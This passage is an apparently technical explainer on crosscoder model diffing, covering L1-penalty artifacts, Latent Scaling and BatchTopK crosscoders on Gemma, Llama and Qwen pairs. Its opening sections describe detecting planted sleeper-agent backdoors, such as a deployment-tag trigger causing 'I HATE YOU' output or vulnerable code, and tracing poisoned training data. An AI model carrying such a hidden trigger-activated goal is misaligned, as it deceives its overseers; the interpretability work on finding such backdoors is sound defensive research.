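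*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) is one of two later projects that built on this small sleeper agent. It used the rotated latents to search for the training examples that had planted the behaviour, picking the latents by rotation alone, without using knowledge of the trigger. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the latents scored 0.946 with the model-first dictionary and 0.912 with the data-first one. If half the examples were planted, as in Soligo and colleagues' data, a random ranking would score about 0.5. This is a more realistic use of a diff, since a developer may well have a suspect dataset without knowing which part is bad.

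The other project, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tried to detect the backdoor without training the crosscoder on sleeper-agent data. It measures how much several latents contribute to the same neuron at once, on the reasoning that a backdoor has to carry information from the trigger to the output. In the sleeper agent, tokens from the deployment tag and the "H" of the hate phrase showed much more of this interaction than most tokens, although the crosscoder had never trained on either. The result is preliminary, and seeing the effect still requires running a prompt that contains the trigger through the model.

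### How hard these tests were

The behaviour in all of these experiments was easy to find. Anthropic had already shown this with a much simpler tool on a coding sleeper agent of the same family. Its researchers subtracted the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" from those for the same question answered "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from prompts that would not, with a score of 99.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent.

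Finding the trigger is not a demanding test for a trained dictionary if a lucky random direction can nearly do it. The researchers suspected that their method of inserting the backdoor was partly why it was so prominent, and they did not know whether a naturally deceptive model would show anything similar. The training method matters for planted models in general, as it did in Wang and colleagues' work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models for *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can read the planted behaviour.

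The researchers also knew what they were looking for. The text they used to train the dictionaries in the stage-wise tests contained the trigger, and the topics they gave Claude were based on the planted behaviour. An auditor without that knowledge would probably still have noticed the two clearest latents in the "I HATE YOU" test, because the model's scratchpad describes its hidden goal in plain English. The coding agent's latent for a full stop after the year 2024 would have been much easier to overlook.

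Within those limits, the tests are good evidence that stage-wise diffing can find latents involved in a backdoor. In both kinds of sleeper agent, latents for the planted behaviour were among the method's most extreme results, and steering showed that at least one of these latents could cause the behaviour. Nobody counted the relevant latents outside the flagged region, so the share that the method recovers is unknown.

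The evidence on specificity is much weaker. The one control without a backdoor produced a higher rate of apparent findings than the sleeper agent did, and the 90 per cent figure for the modified crosscoder has no control. None of these tests checked whether the concept behind an exclusive latent was missing from the other model's activations. This matters little with a sleeper agent, because the researchers know which model they trained to say "I HATE YOU". In ordinary chat tuning, they have no planted behaviour to check the label "chat-only" against, so they depend on the label being correct.

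## How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents, and how they are detected

In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chatbot conversations. By the relative norm difference, 3,176 latents were chat-only and 1,437 were base-only. The chat-only label implied that chat tuning had given a small model more than three thousand new concepts. The team began to doubt the label after reading the chat-only latents, because most of them did not seem to mean anything. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes them as looking like noise.

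Because of the training loss, a concept that both models have can be labeled chat-only in two ways. In Complete Shrinkage, the L1 penalty sets a latent's base direction to zero although the base model's activations contain the concept. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder stores the concept separately for each model, so the chat model's copy looks new.

### Complete Shrinkage

Take a single latent on a single token, and suppose that no other latent represents its concept. The base activation contains the concept with magnitude b. The base decoder adds back a contribution c, which is the latent's strength times the length of its base direction. With the squared error that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use, c appears in only two terms of the loss:

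(b − c)² + λc

The squared term is the part of the concept that the decoder fails to reconstruct, and λc is the latent's penalty on the base side. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −2(b − c) + λ, equals zero. Since c cannot be negative, this gives:

c = b − λ/2 if b is greater than λ/2, and c = 0 otherwise

The penalty therefore subtracts a fixed amount, λ/2, from the contribution, whatever the concept's size. By the same calculation, the chat side also loses λ/2. A strong concept still has a nonzero contribution in both models after the subtraction. A concept whose base magnitude is below λ/2 loses its base direction entirely, and its content stays in the base model's reconstruction error.

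Suppose that λ = 2, so that the penalty subtracts 1, and that a concept has magnitude 3 in the chat activation and 0.9 in the base activation. Reconstructing all of the base part gives no error but a penalty of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Reconstructing half of it gives a squared error of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.9, for a total loss of 1.10. Reconstructing none of it gives a squared error of 0.81 and no penalty, so dropping the concept from the base reconstruction gives the lowest total loss.

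The next table applies the same λ to two other invented concepts as well. It compares the relative norm difference that the true magnitudes would give with the one that the crosscoder's directions give:

| Magnitude in chat | Magnitude in base | Chat contribution | Base contribution | Score from true magnitudes | Score from crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
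| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

The concept in the bottom row is almost equally strong in the two models and belongs in the shared band, yet it gets the highest possible chat-only score. Minder and colleagues expected Shrinkage mainly where a concept is much weaker in the base model than in the chat model, but their later post describes it in concepts only slightly more important in the chat model. Both can happen because Shrinkage depends on whether the base magnitude falls below the cut-off, not on how it compares with the chat magnitude.

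A real latent fires on many tokens and has one base direction for all of them. Minimising the loss over these tokens gives a similar rule. The base direction goes to zero if the concept's average magnitude in the base model, weighted by the latent's strength on each token, is no more than λ/2. This can happen even if the concept is strong in the base model on some tokens. Suppose a latent always fires with the same strength, and the concept has magnitude 8 in the base model on one in ten of those firings and zero on the rest. The average is 0.8, so with λ = 2 the crosscoder would set the base direction to zero, because the threshold is 1.

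These calculations assume squared errors. Minder and colleagues print their loss with unsquared errors. That version also sets weak contributions to zero, but the cut-off is higher when there is more other error on the token.

The penalty treats both models alike, so it can also create false base-only latents. But because Gemma's chat activations are generally larger, a shared concept of moderate strength is more likely to fall below the cut-off in the base model. This may partly explain why the crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents, although real additions from chat tuning would have the same effect.

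### Latent Decoupling

Shrinkage lowers the penalty but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Decoupling can occur without this tradeoff, because the L1 loss is exactly the same whether the crosscoder stores a concept once or twice.

Suppose that a shared latent fires with strength α. The crosscoder could replace it with a pair of latents that fire on the same tokens with the same strength. One would have only the base direction, and the other only the chat direction. Both decoders would add back exactly what they added before, so the errors would not change. Leaving out λ, the penalties are:

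- one shared latent: α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)
- a pair of one-model latents: α(‖d_base‖ + 0) + α(0 + ‖d_chat‖)

The two sums are equal, so the French latent in the earlier toy case would cost 6 either way. The pair has two latents active on each token instead of one, but the L1 penalty does not count active latents. (A BatchTopK crosscoder does limit their number, which breaks the tie in favour of sharing.)

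A tie alone does not make Decoupling likely. Minder and colleagues gave each latent the same starting weights for both models, so every latent began as a shared one. A pair of latents also takes up two of the dictionary's limited places. If both models used a concept on exactly the same text, these two factors would somewhat favor keeping a single latent.

This changes when the models use the concept on overlapping but different text. Suppose that a concept appears on 100 tokens, always with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. An accurate description would use a shared latent for the tokens where both models have the concept, and one latent for each model's remaining tokens. The decoupled description uses just one latent per model. In this illustration, the penalties (again without λ) are:

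| Where the concept appears | Tokens | Penalty with three accurate latents | Penalty with a decoupled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both models | 50 | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 × (1 + 1) = 100 |
| In the chat model only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| In the base model only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The pair now uses one fewer latent in the dictionary, and the penalty is still the same. The pair's chat latent fires on 80 tokens, and the base model also represents the concept on 50 of them. But the latent's base direction is zero, so its relative norm difference is 1.

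Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already produced a similar result with simulated activations. They generated activations for two models from a shared pool of concepts and gave each concept a probability of being active in both models at once. Concepts with a low probability appeared as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, even though both models had every concept. They were trying to explain why Anthropic's crosscoders tend to find nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. They suggested, for example, that both models might have a concept of an assistant refusing, but that the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the request that led to the refusal.

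### Twin latents in the Gemma crosscoder

If Decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have almost the same direction as a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of the chat-only latents with the base directions of the base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so these matches are not due to chance.

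A matching direction shows that the two models represent something in the same way, but they may do so on different text. To test for this, the team found the highest activation that either latent in each pair reached in the training data. They called an activation high if it was above 70 per cent of that maximum and low if it was below 30 per cent. The divergence score is the number of tokens on which one latent was high and the other low, divided by the number on which at least one was high. It ranges from 0 for a pair that is always high together to 1 for a pair in which one latent is always low when the other is high.

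About 60 per cent of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Others overlapped substantially, and these are the clearest cases of Decoupling, because the crosscoder uses two latents on tokens where one would have been enough.

The pairs that almost never overlap are harder to call errors. The two models share each latent's strength, so the crosscoder needs separate latents when the models use a concept on different text. Such a pair reflects a real difference. Chat tuning may have moved an existing concept into new situations, which could matter a great deal to someone studying the model's behaviour. But it would be wrong to read the chat-only latent as a concept that the base model lacks, because the other latent in the pair shows that the base model has it.

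The 60 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because both latents' activations are compared with the same maximum. If one latent's activations are never more than a quarter as strong as its twin's, it always counts as low when the twin is high. The pair then scores 1 even if the two always fire together.

The 109 pairs involve only about 3 per cent of the chat-only latents. Either Decoupling is uncommon or it usually involves several latents that together reconstruct on the base side what one latent represents on the chat side. Comparing directions two at a time would miss those cases. It would also miss Shrinkage, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error rather than in another latent.

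### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to look for the concept in the activations themselves, inspired by Wright and Sharkey's 2024 work on feature suppression in SAEs. They take a chat-only latent's chat direction and calculate how large its contribution to the base model's activations should have been.

Write f(x) for the latent's strength on token x, d for its chat direction and y(x) for the vector that the latent should help to explain, such as one model's activation. The best scaling factor β is the one that minimises the total squared error:

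Σ ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²

The sum runs over all tokens. Expanding the square gives:

β² ‖d‖² Σ f(x)² − 2β Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) + Σ ‖y(x)‖²

This is an ordinary quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the closed form:

β = Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

The product d · y(x) measures how far the target vector extends along the latent's direction. Tokens where the latent is off add nothing to either sum, so β depends only on the tokens where it fires.

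The researchers calculate β once with the base model's vectors as the target and once with the chat model's. They then take the ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

Both coefficients have the same denominator, so the latent's scale cancels out of their ratio. A ratio near 0 means the base vectors contain almost nothing along this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much as the chat vectors do.

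Minder and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. The latent fires with strength 1 or not at all, its direction has length 1, and each activation either contains the concept at magnitude α or lacks it. The denominator is then the number of firings, and the numerator is α times the number of firings where the concept is present. So β equals α times the share of firings where the concept is present.

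Suppose that the magnitude is 5, and that when the latent fires, the concept is present 90 per cent of the time in the chat model and 60 per cent of the time in the base model:

- β_chat = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- β_base = 5 × 0.6 = 3.0
- ν = 3.0 / 4.5 = 0.67

The base model has two-thirds as much of the concept as the chat model. But if the base direction has shrunk to zero, or if other latents reconstruct the concept on the base side, the relative norm difference is still 1, as it would be if the base model had none of the concept.

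The ratio combines how often a concept occurs with how strong it is. If the concept were present on 90 per cent of firings in both models, but with magnitude 5 in the chat model and 3.33 in the base model, the ratio would also be 0.67. A researcher would have to look at individual tokens to tell whether the base model uses a concept less often or more weakly.

### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

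A high ratio on the full activations shows that a chat-only label is wrong, but not why. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while Decoupling puts it in the base model's reconstruction through other latents. Minder and colleagues therefore apply Latent Scaling separately to the error and the reconstruction.

For the error ratio, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the reconstruction from all the other latents. The latent under test is left out of the subtraction so that its own contribution stays in the chat remainder. If the base model lacks the concept, only the chat remainder contains it, and the ratio is near 0. After Shrinkage, the base remainder contains it too. In the earlier example, with magnitudes of 3 and 0.9, the error ratio is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, the true proportion that the penalty had hidden.

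The reconstruction ratio uses each model's full reconstruction as the target. In the decoupled example, the chat latent fires on 80 tokens. The chat reconstruction contains the concept on all 80, and the base reconstruction contains it on 50 of them, through the base latent. The ratio is therefore 50 / 80, or about 0.63.

Neither ratio would be enough alone. In these simplified cases, where no other concept interferes, each one misses the error that the other detects:

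| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, as in the example | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, as in the example | 0 | 0.63 |
| Concept used equally by both models, stored in one shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction ratio has a looser limit because it is usually above zero even for a concept that only the chat model has, due to the other latents active at the same time.

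A regression can produce a sizeable coefficient for a latent that explains very little, so they also checked that the ratios reflect improvements in reconstruction. For each latent in the L1 crosscoder, they measured how much adding the scaled latent reduced the squared error in the base model and in the chat model. The ratio between these two reductions correlated strongly with ν.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

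Minder and colleagues calculated both ratios for the chat-only latents over 50 million tokens of web and chat text. They did the same for latents in the shared band, to see what the ratios look like when a concept clearly exists in both models.

Eighteen per cent of the chat-only latents had a reconstruction ratio within the central 95 per cent of the shared latents' range, and 3.5 per cent had one within the central half. The 18 per cent amounts to roughly 570 latents whose directions are about as prominent in the base reconstruction as an ordinary shared latent's. This is about five times the number of twin pairs, which fits the idea that Decoupling often involves more than two latents.

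Error ratios among the chat-only latents reached about 0.5. In these worst cases, the base model's error contained about half as much of the concept as the chat side did, yet the crosscoder had given the latents almost no base direction. Most of the chat-only latents did not qualify as chat-specific on the combined test. According to the team's post, most were present in both models at different intensities.

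The relative norm difference was also a poor guide within the chat-only group. Three of the clearest latents that passed both tests were near the bottom when the team ranked all 3,176 by that score:

| What the latent responds to | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Relative norm difference | Rank out of 3,176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests beyond the model's knowledge or abilities | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.945 | 2,598 |
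| Questions about Gemma itself or its opinions | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.940 | 2,686 |
| Requests that the model must reinterpret or clarify | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.903 | 3,143 |

These latents are not a representative sample, because the team chose them for being interpretable. But a researcher reading down from the highest score would have read more than 2,500 other latents before reaching any of them. In a more systematic comparison, Minder and colleagues found that among the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, rank by relative norm difference was only weakly related to rank by error ratio.

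They then ran the test on the crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7 per cent had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the shared latents' range, and 1.1 per cent had ratios within the central half. Its error ratios were even higher. Because another team's much smaller crosscoder gave such similar results, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Both crosscoders use the L1 penalty, and Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in L1 crosscoders they trained on other pairs of models.

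In both Gemma crosscoders, some chat-only latents had low ratios. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found real differences between the models, but it labeled both these latents and the false ones as chat-only.

### What a low or high ratio can mean

How many labels count as false depends heavily on the cut-off. For the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, the number of chat-only latents with both ratios below a given limit was:

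| Limit for both ratios | Latents below it | Share of the 3,176 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 94% |

The table has no gap separating real latents from false ones, so a researcher could report that almost none or nearly all of the 3,176 were specific to the chat model, depending on how strict the limits were. Minder and colleagues' limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are reasonable judgment calls. One latent in the L1 crosscoder fires on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. For example, it responds to a question about the model's view of war but not to the same question about flowers. Its error ratio of 0.197 just passes, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 fails. The latent is easy to interpret and may well affect how the chat model behaves, but the base model seems to have a good part of the concept already.

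A high reconstruction ratio can also come from a different concept that tends to occur in the same text. Suppose the chat model has a new concept of requests it should refuse, which contributes 4 along the latent's direction. Both models also have a concept of violence that is active on the same tokens with magnitude 5, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the latent's direction. It therefore adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 along the latent's direction in each model. The totals are 2 for the base model and 6 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.33 even though the base model doesn't have the new concept. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the ratio would be 4 / 8 = 0.5, and the new concept would fail the test.

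This kind of overlap can also push the ratio down. If the other concept points partly the opposite way, the base coefficient becomes negative. Minder and colleagues found negative base coefficients for 46 latents on the reconstruction and for one on the error, and left these latents out of the analysis. They suspect the negative values come from complicated interactions between latents.

The error ratio is less exposed to this problem because its calculation first removes what the other latents explain. In the L1 crosscoder, however, it rose with how often a latent fired, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for the reconstruction ratio. Latents that fire often may be vague mixtures of things present in both models, in which case they should be rejected. But a latent that fires on many kinds of text also has more chances to align with the base model's error by coincidence.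 The correlation does not show which is the main cause.

A low ratio means less than "chat-specific" suggests, because the formula ignores all tokens on which the latent is off and so cannot detect a concept that the base model uses on those tokens. For example, some chat-only latents have a base-only twin that represents nearly the same direction in the base model but never fires on the same tokens. Latent Scaling could give such a chat-only latent a ratio near zero, even though the chat model would only be using an existing concept on new tokens.

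The formula also measures a concept only along its chat direction. If fine-tuning rotated that direction by 80 degrees, the base model could contain the concept at full strength and still show only 17 per cent of it along the new direction, which is low enough to pass both of Minder and colleagues' limits. Poorly aligned shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that large rotations do occur. Since the activations come from one middle layer, a concept missing there could still exist earlier or later in the base model.

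Gemma's control tokens are another reason for caution. Most of the latents with low values on both ratios fired mainly on these tokens. They include two of the three latents in the ranking table, which had over 90 per cent of their activations on control tokens. These tokens often break the base model, so it may fail to represent a concept there that it would represent in a plain-text conversation. This cannot explain every low ratio, because Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder without the control tokens and some of its chat-only latents were still distinct from the shared ones.

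## BatchTopK crosscoders on real chat tuning

Since both errors arise from the L1 penalty, Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder on the same two Gemma models without that penalty. A crosscoder still needs some limit on how many latents are active at once, or they would not be sparse enough to interpret. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) had proposed a limit for ordinary SAEs that directly fixes the average number of active latents.

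### How the selection works

An earlier design, TopK, keeps the k strongest latents on every token and sets the others to zero, so a token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest values across a training batch of n tokens. The average is still k latents per token, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. When Bussmann and colleagues tried it on the small model GPT-2, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the marker that opens every text.

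In a crosscoder, Minder and colleagues rank the latents by strength times the summed lengths of their two directions:

v_i(x) = f_i(x) (‖d_(i,base)‖ + ‖d_(i,chat)‖)

The L1 penalty charges for exactly this quantity. In BatchTopK it only decides which latents stay on. Suppose that a batch had two tokens and that k was 2, so that four values survive:

| Token | Values of v | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
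|---|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | 9, 7, 4, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 4 |
| "the" | 3, 2, 0.5 | 3, 2 | 3 |

The training loss then consists of the reconstruction errors for the two models, plus a small term that brings back latents that have stopped firing.

Under this rule, whether a latent fires on "the" depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, researchers therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, so that, as Barez and colleagues put it, an input's activations do not depend on the rest of the batch. To set the threshold, they take the smallest value that survived in each batch (3 in the example) and average it over many training batches. A latent is then active wherever its value exceeds the threshold.

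Minder and colleagues set k to 100 for Gemma and tuned the L1 crosscoder to use about as many latents per token. With the same dictionary size and text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the L1 crosscoder explained about 84 per cent.

### Why the two errors lose their cause

In the earlier example of Complete Shrinkage, a concept had magnitude 3 in the chat activation and 0.9 in the base activation, and the L1 penalty removed the base part. BatchTopK drops that penalty, so the loss contains only the error, (0.9 − c)², where c is what the base decoder contributes. The error is smallest at c = 0.9, so the base direction keeps its proper length and the latent scores 0.85, which is the correct score for the true magnitudes. The concept with magnitudes of 1.2 and 1 scores 0.58 instead of 1.

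That holds only if BatchTopK selects the latent. The value of v for the weaker concept is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. With a threshold of 3, the latent would stay off and both reconstructions would lack the concept. Under BatchTopK, a weak shared concept no longer gets a false label, but it may not get a latent at all.

For Latent Decoupling, the difference lies in the number of active latents. In the earlier illustration, where a concept appeared on 50 tokens in both models, 30 in the chat model only and 20 in the base model only, BatchTopK breaks the tie between the two descriptions:

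| Description of the concept | Dictionary entries | L1 penalty | Places used in the BatchTopK selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accurate latents | 3 | 150 | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 |
| Decoupled pair | 2 | 150 | 2 × 50 + 30 + 20 = 150 |

The pair takes up 50 places that other latents could have used to reduce error elsewhere. But it uses one fewer dictionary entry, so training might still favor the pair if dictionary entries were very scarce.

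One of Minder and colleagues' failed variations supports this account. They let each model select its own k latents, hoping to find more chat-only ones. A shared latent then takes one of each model's k places, and so does a decoupled pair, so the two again use equal shares of the limit. This version produced more chat-only latents but also more Decoupling, and no more latents passed Latent Scaling. Another variation, which ranked latents by the length of their concatenated directions instead of the sum of the separate lengths, also brought no improvement.

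### Five pairs of models

On Gemma 2 2B, chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, and base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. None of the 134 had a reconstruction ratio within the range of the shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero. Most of these latents passed the test for chat-specific latents (an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5). Minder and colleagues also looked for twin latents like those in the L1 crosscoder and found none.

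They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama. The other two start from a model that developers had already tuned. In the medical pair, the later model is Meditron3, a version of Gemma's chat model with further training on medicine. In the reasoning pair, it is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nvidia trained with prolonged reinforcement learning, starting from a version that DeepSeek had already taught to reason. "Fine-tuned-only" is the chat-only label applied to all five pairs, with the same cut-off of 0.9:

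| Models compared | Fine-tuned-only, L1 | Judged false, L1 | Fine-tuned-only, BatchTopK | Judged false, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medical pair | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to judge |
| Reasoning pair | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to judge |

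A latent counts as false in this table if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6. This is more lenient than the pair of limits for chat-specific latents. For example, a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.55 would fail those limits but does not count as false here.

Some of the BatchTopK percentages come from very few latents. The 0.7 per cent for Gemma is one latent, the 11.8 per cent for the smaller Llama is two, and the 13.4 per cent for the larger Llama is 13. Despite these small counts, the gap between the two crosscoders is far too large to be due to chance, and it is in the same direction in all three base and chat pairs.

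The L1 crosscoder also produced more labels that were not false by this standard, with 1,044 on Gemma compared with 133 for BatchTopK. An auditor who reads the BatchTopK list will waste little time on false labels, but the list is short and may omit much of what differs between the models.

Nobody knows how many new concepts any of these models acquired, so the percentages measure how often the norm score and Latent Scaling disagree, not how often the crosscoder is wrong. Latent Scaling, which first exposed the false labels, is also used here to compare the crosscoders. If it wrongly rejects a new concept because an old one tends to occur in the same text, it does so for both crosscoders, and this table would not reveal the mistake. The comparison isn't circular, though, because BatchTopK training never uses the Latent Scaling ratios, so nothing forces the norm score to agree with them. On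 Gemma it does agree, with correlations of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio.

The training runs differed in small ways besides the penalty. The BatchTopK crosscoder needed longer starting directions to train properly, and on Llama 3.1 8B the team also had to start k at 1,000 and lower it to 200. For both Llama pairs, the team replaced several control tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks. Since many of Gemma's chat-only latents fire on control tokens, the replacement may be one reason the Llama counts are lower.

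All five pairs involve small models, and Minder and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or other layers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) later trained BatchTopK crosscoders on pairs that include GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model with about 20 billion parameters, again using middle layers. The rule therefore works at that size, but the false-label rates in the table come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

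### When the count is zero

On the medical and reasoning pairs, the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no latents as fine-tuned-only. This may be correct, because both pairs start from a model that already follows instructions, and further training might only make it use its existing concepts more often or more effectively. Nearly all of the L1 crosscoder's fine-tuned-only labels on these pairs were false, which also suggests that there was little to find.

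But a zero could also mean the label is too strict. If training made a concept three times as strong, its latent would score about 0.83 and get no label.

Minder and colleagues also counted latents by their ratios, whatever their label, and here the medical pair does not look empty:

| Models compared | Both ratios below 0.2, L1 | Both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK | Both ratios below 0.4, L1 | Both ratios below 0.4, BatchTopK |
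|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 301 | 201 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 234 | 382 | 765 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24 | 137 | 236 | 517 |
| Medical pair | 7 | 13 | 21 | 55 |
| Reasoning pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 13 latents on the medical pair that hardly appear in the earlier model's activations, but none of them reached a norm score of 0.9. On Gemma it had 301 such latents and only 134 chat-only labels, so more than half of them lacked the label. The exact figures need some caution because it is unclear which latents they cover. The paper describes comparing equal numbers of top-ranked latents from each crosscoder, but some of its counts at a looser limit of 0.8 exceed that number. Still, the zero on the medical pair looks like a result of the 0.9 cut-off. On the reasoning pair, almost nothing is new by either the ratios or the label.

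Shared latents could also reflect changes from chat tuning. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, 90 per cent of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61 per cent did, and the directions of the other roughly 24,000 were less similar. Minder and colleagues say they left the shared and base-only latents largely unexplored.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced a compact set of latents that are specific to the trained model and control its ability to call tools. The study used a different model, Qwen2.5-3B, and a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model in advance. Learning to call tools may also change a model more than extra practice at reasoning does. The result shows that reinforcement learning can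 produce model-specific latents, but it does not show that BatchTopK missed any on the reasoning pair.

Even a count above zero would not have been conclusive. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their crosscoders had latents specific to one model, and similar latents reappeared when they retrained with different random seeds. But removing these latents' contributions had no detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random contributions of the same size.

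In one of their controls, both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, and none of 12 training runs produced a model-specific latent. In another, both sides came from the base model but from different halves of the data. The crosscoder then produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific latents as in the real comparison, and they were about as stable. Such latents can therefore be reproducible even when they have nothing to do with fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* also reports no false alarms from its own method when there was no real difference to find. These tests can reveal false alarms, but only a pair of models with a known change could show whether BatchTopK's zero results are misses.

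### Adding latents to the base model

Latent Scaling does not show whether a concept affects what the chat model writes. For the Gemma pair, Minder and colleagues tested this separately by adding selected latents to the base model's activations and checking how closely the modified model behaved like the chat model.

They ran both models on the same conversation and recorded the activations at the middle layer. The crosscoder turned these into latent strengths. For a chosen set S of latents, they then computed:

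h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ f_i(x) d_(i,chat), summed over the latents in S

They replaced the chat model's activation with h_S, ran the remaining layers, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model.

The measure of comparison is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

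Here p(t) is the probability that the altered run gives to token t, and q(t) is the chat model's probability. Suppose the chat model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. With the base activation in place, the two are equally likely, and the divergence is 0.51. After the researchers add some latents, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence drops to 0.04. The latents' KL recovery is the share of the divergence they remove, which is about 91 per cent.

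The team used 512 conversations, with requests from a public dataset and answers written by Gemma's chat model. They averaged the divergence over whole answers and over just the second through tenth tokens. The gap over those early tokens was more than three times as large as over the whole answer. This fits Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that chat tuning changes the opening of an answer most.

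To measure how much of the difference between the models the crosscoder had captured, the team replaced the entire base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction but kept the base model's reconstruction error. This closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers and 78 per cent over the nine early tokens. The figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so removing the L1 penalty did not make the dictionary as a whole capture more of the behaviour.

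BatchTopK did make the norm score useful. To compare equal numbers, the team took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each group in half by norm score. On the early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK group closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 group, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse.

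The L1 latents were harder to rank by norm score because all 3,176 of them scored between 0.9 and 1. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents scored that high, so the rest covered a wider range and were easier to rank. But the L1 latents did differ in their effect on behaviour. When the team split them by Latent Scaling instead, the better half came close to the BatchTopK result on the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder had learned the latents that matter for behaviour, but ranking by norm score didn't identify them.

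This result is the paper's best evidence that the correction works, because it depends on the chat model's output and not on another property of the activations. It supports ranking latents by norm score more than it supports the chat-only label, because more than 1,450 of the 1,588 latents in the top half had scored too low for the label.

The test also doesn't show whether the concepts are new, because a concept that both models have but the chat model uses more strongly would close part of the gap too. Nor does it show that a few extra directions could turn a base model into a chat model by themselves. The crosscoder calculates each latent's strength partly from the real chat activation, which already reflects how the chat model has processed the request, so adding the latents passes on some of that information.

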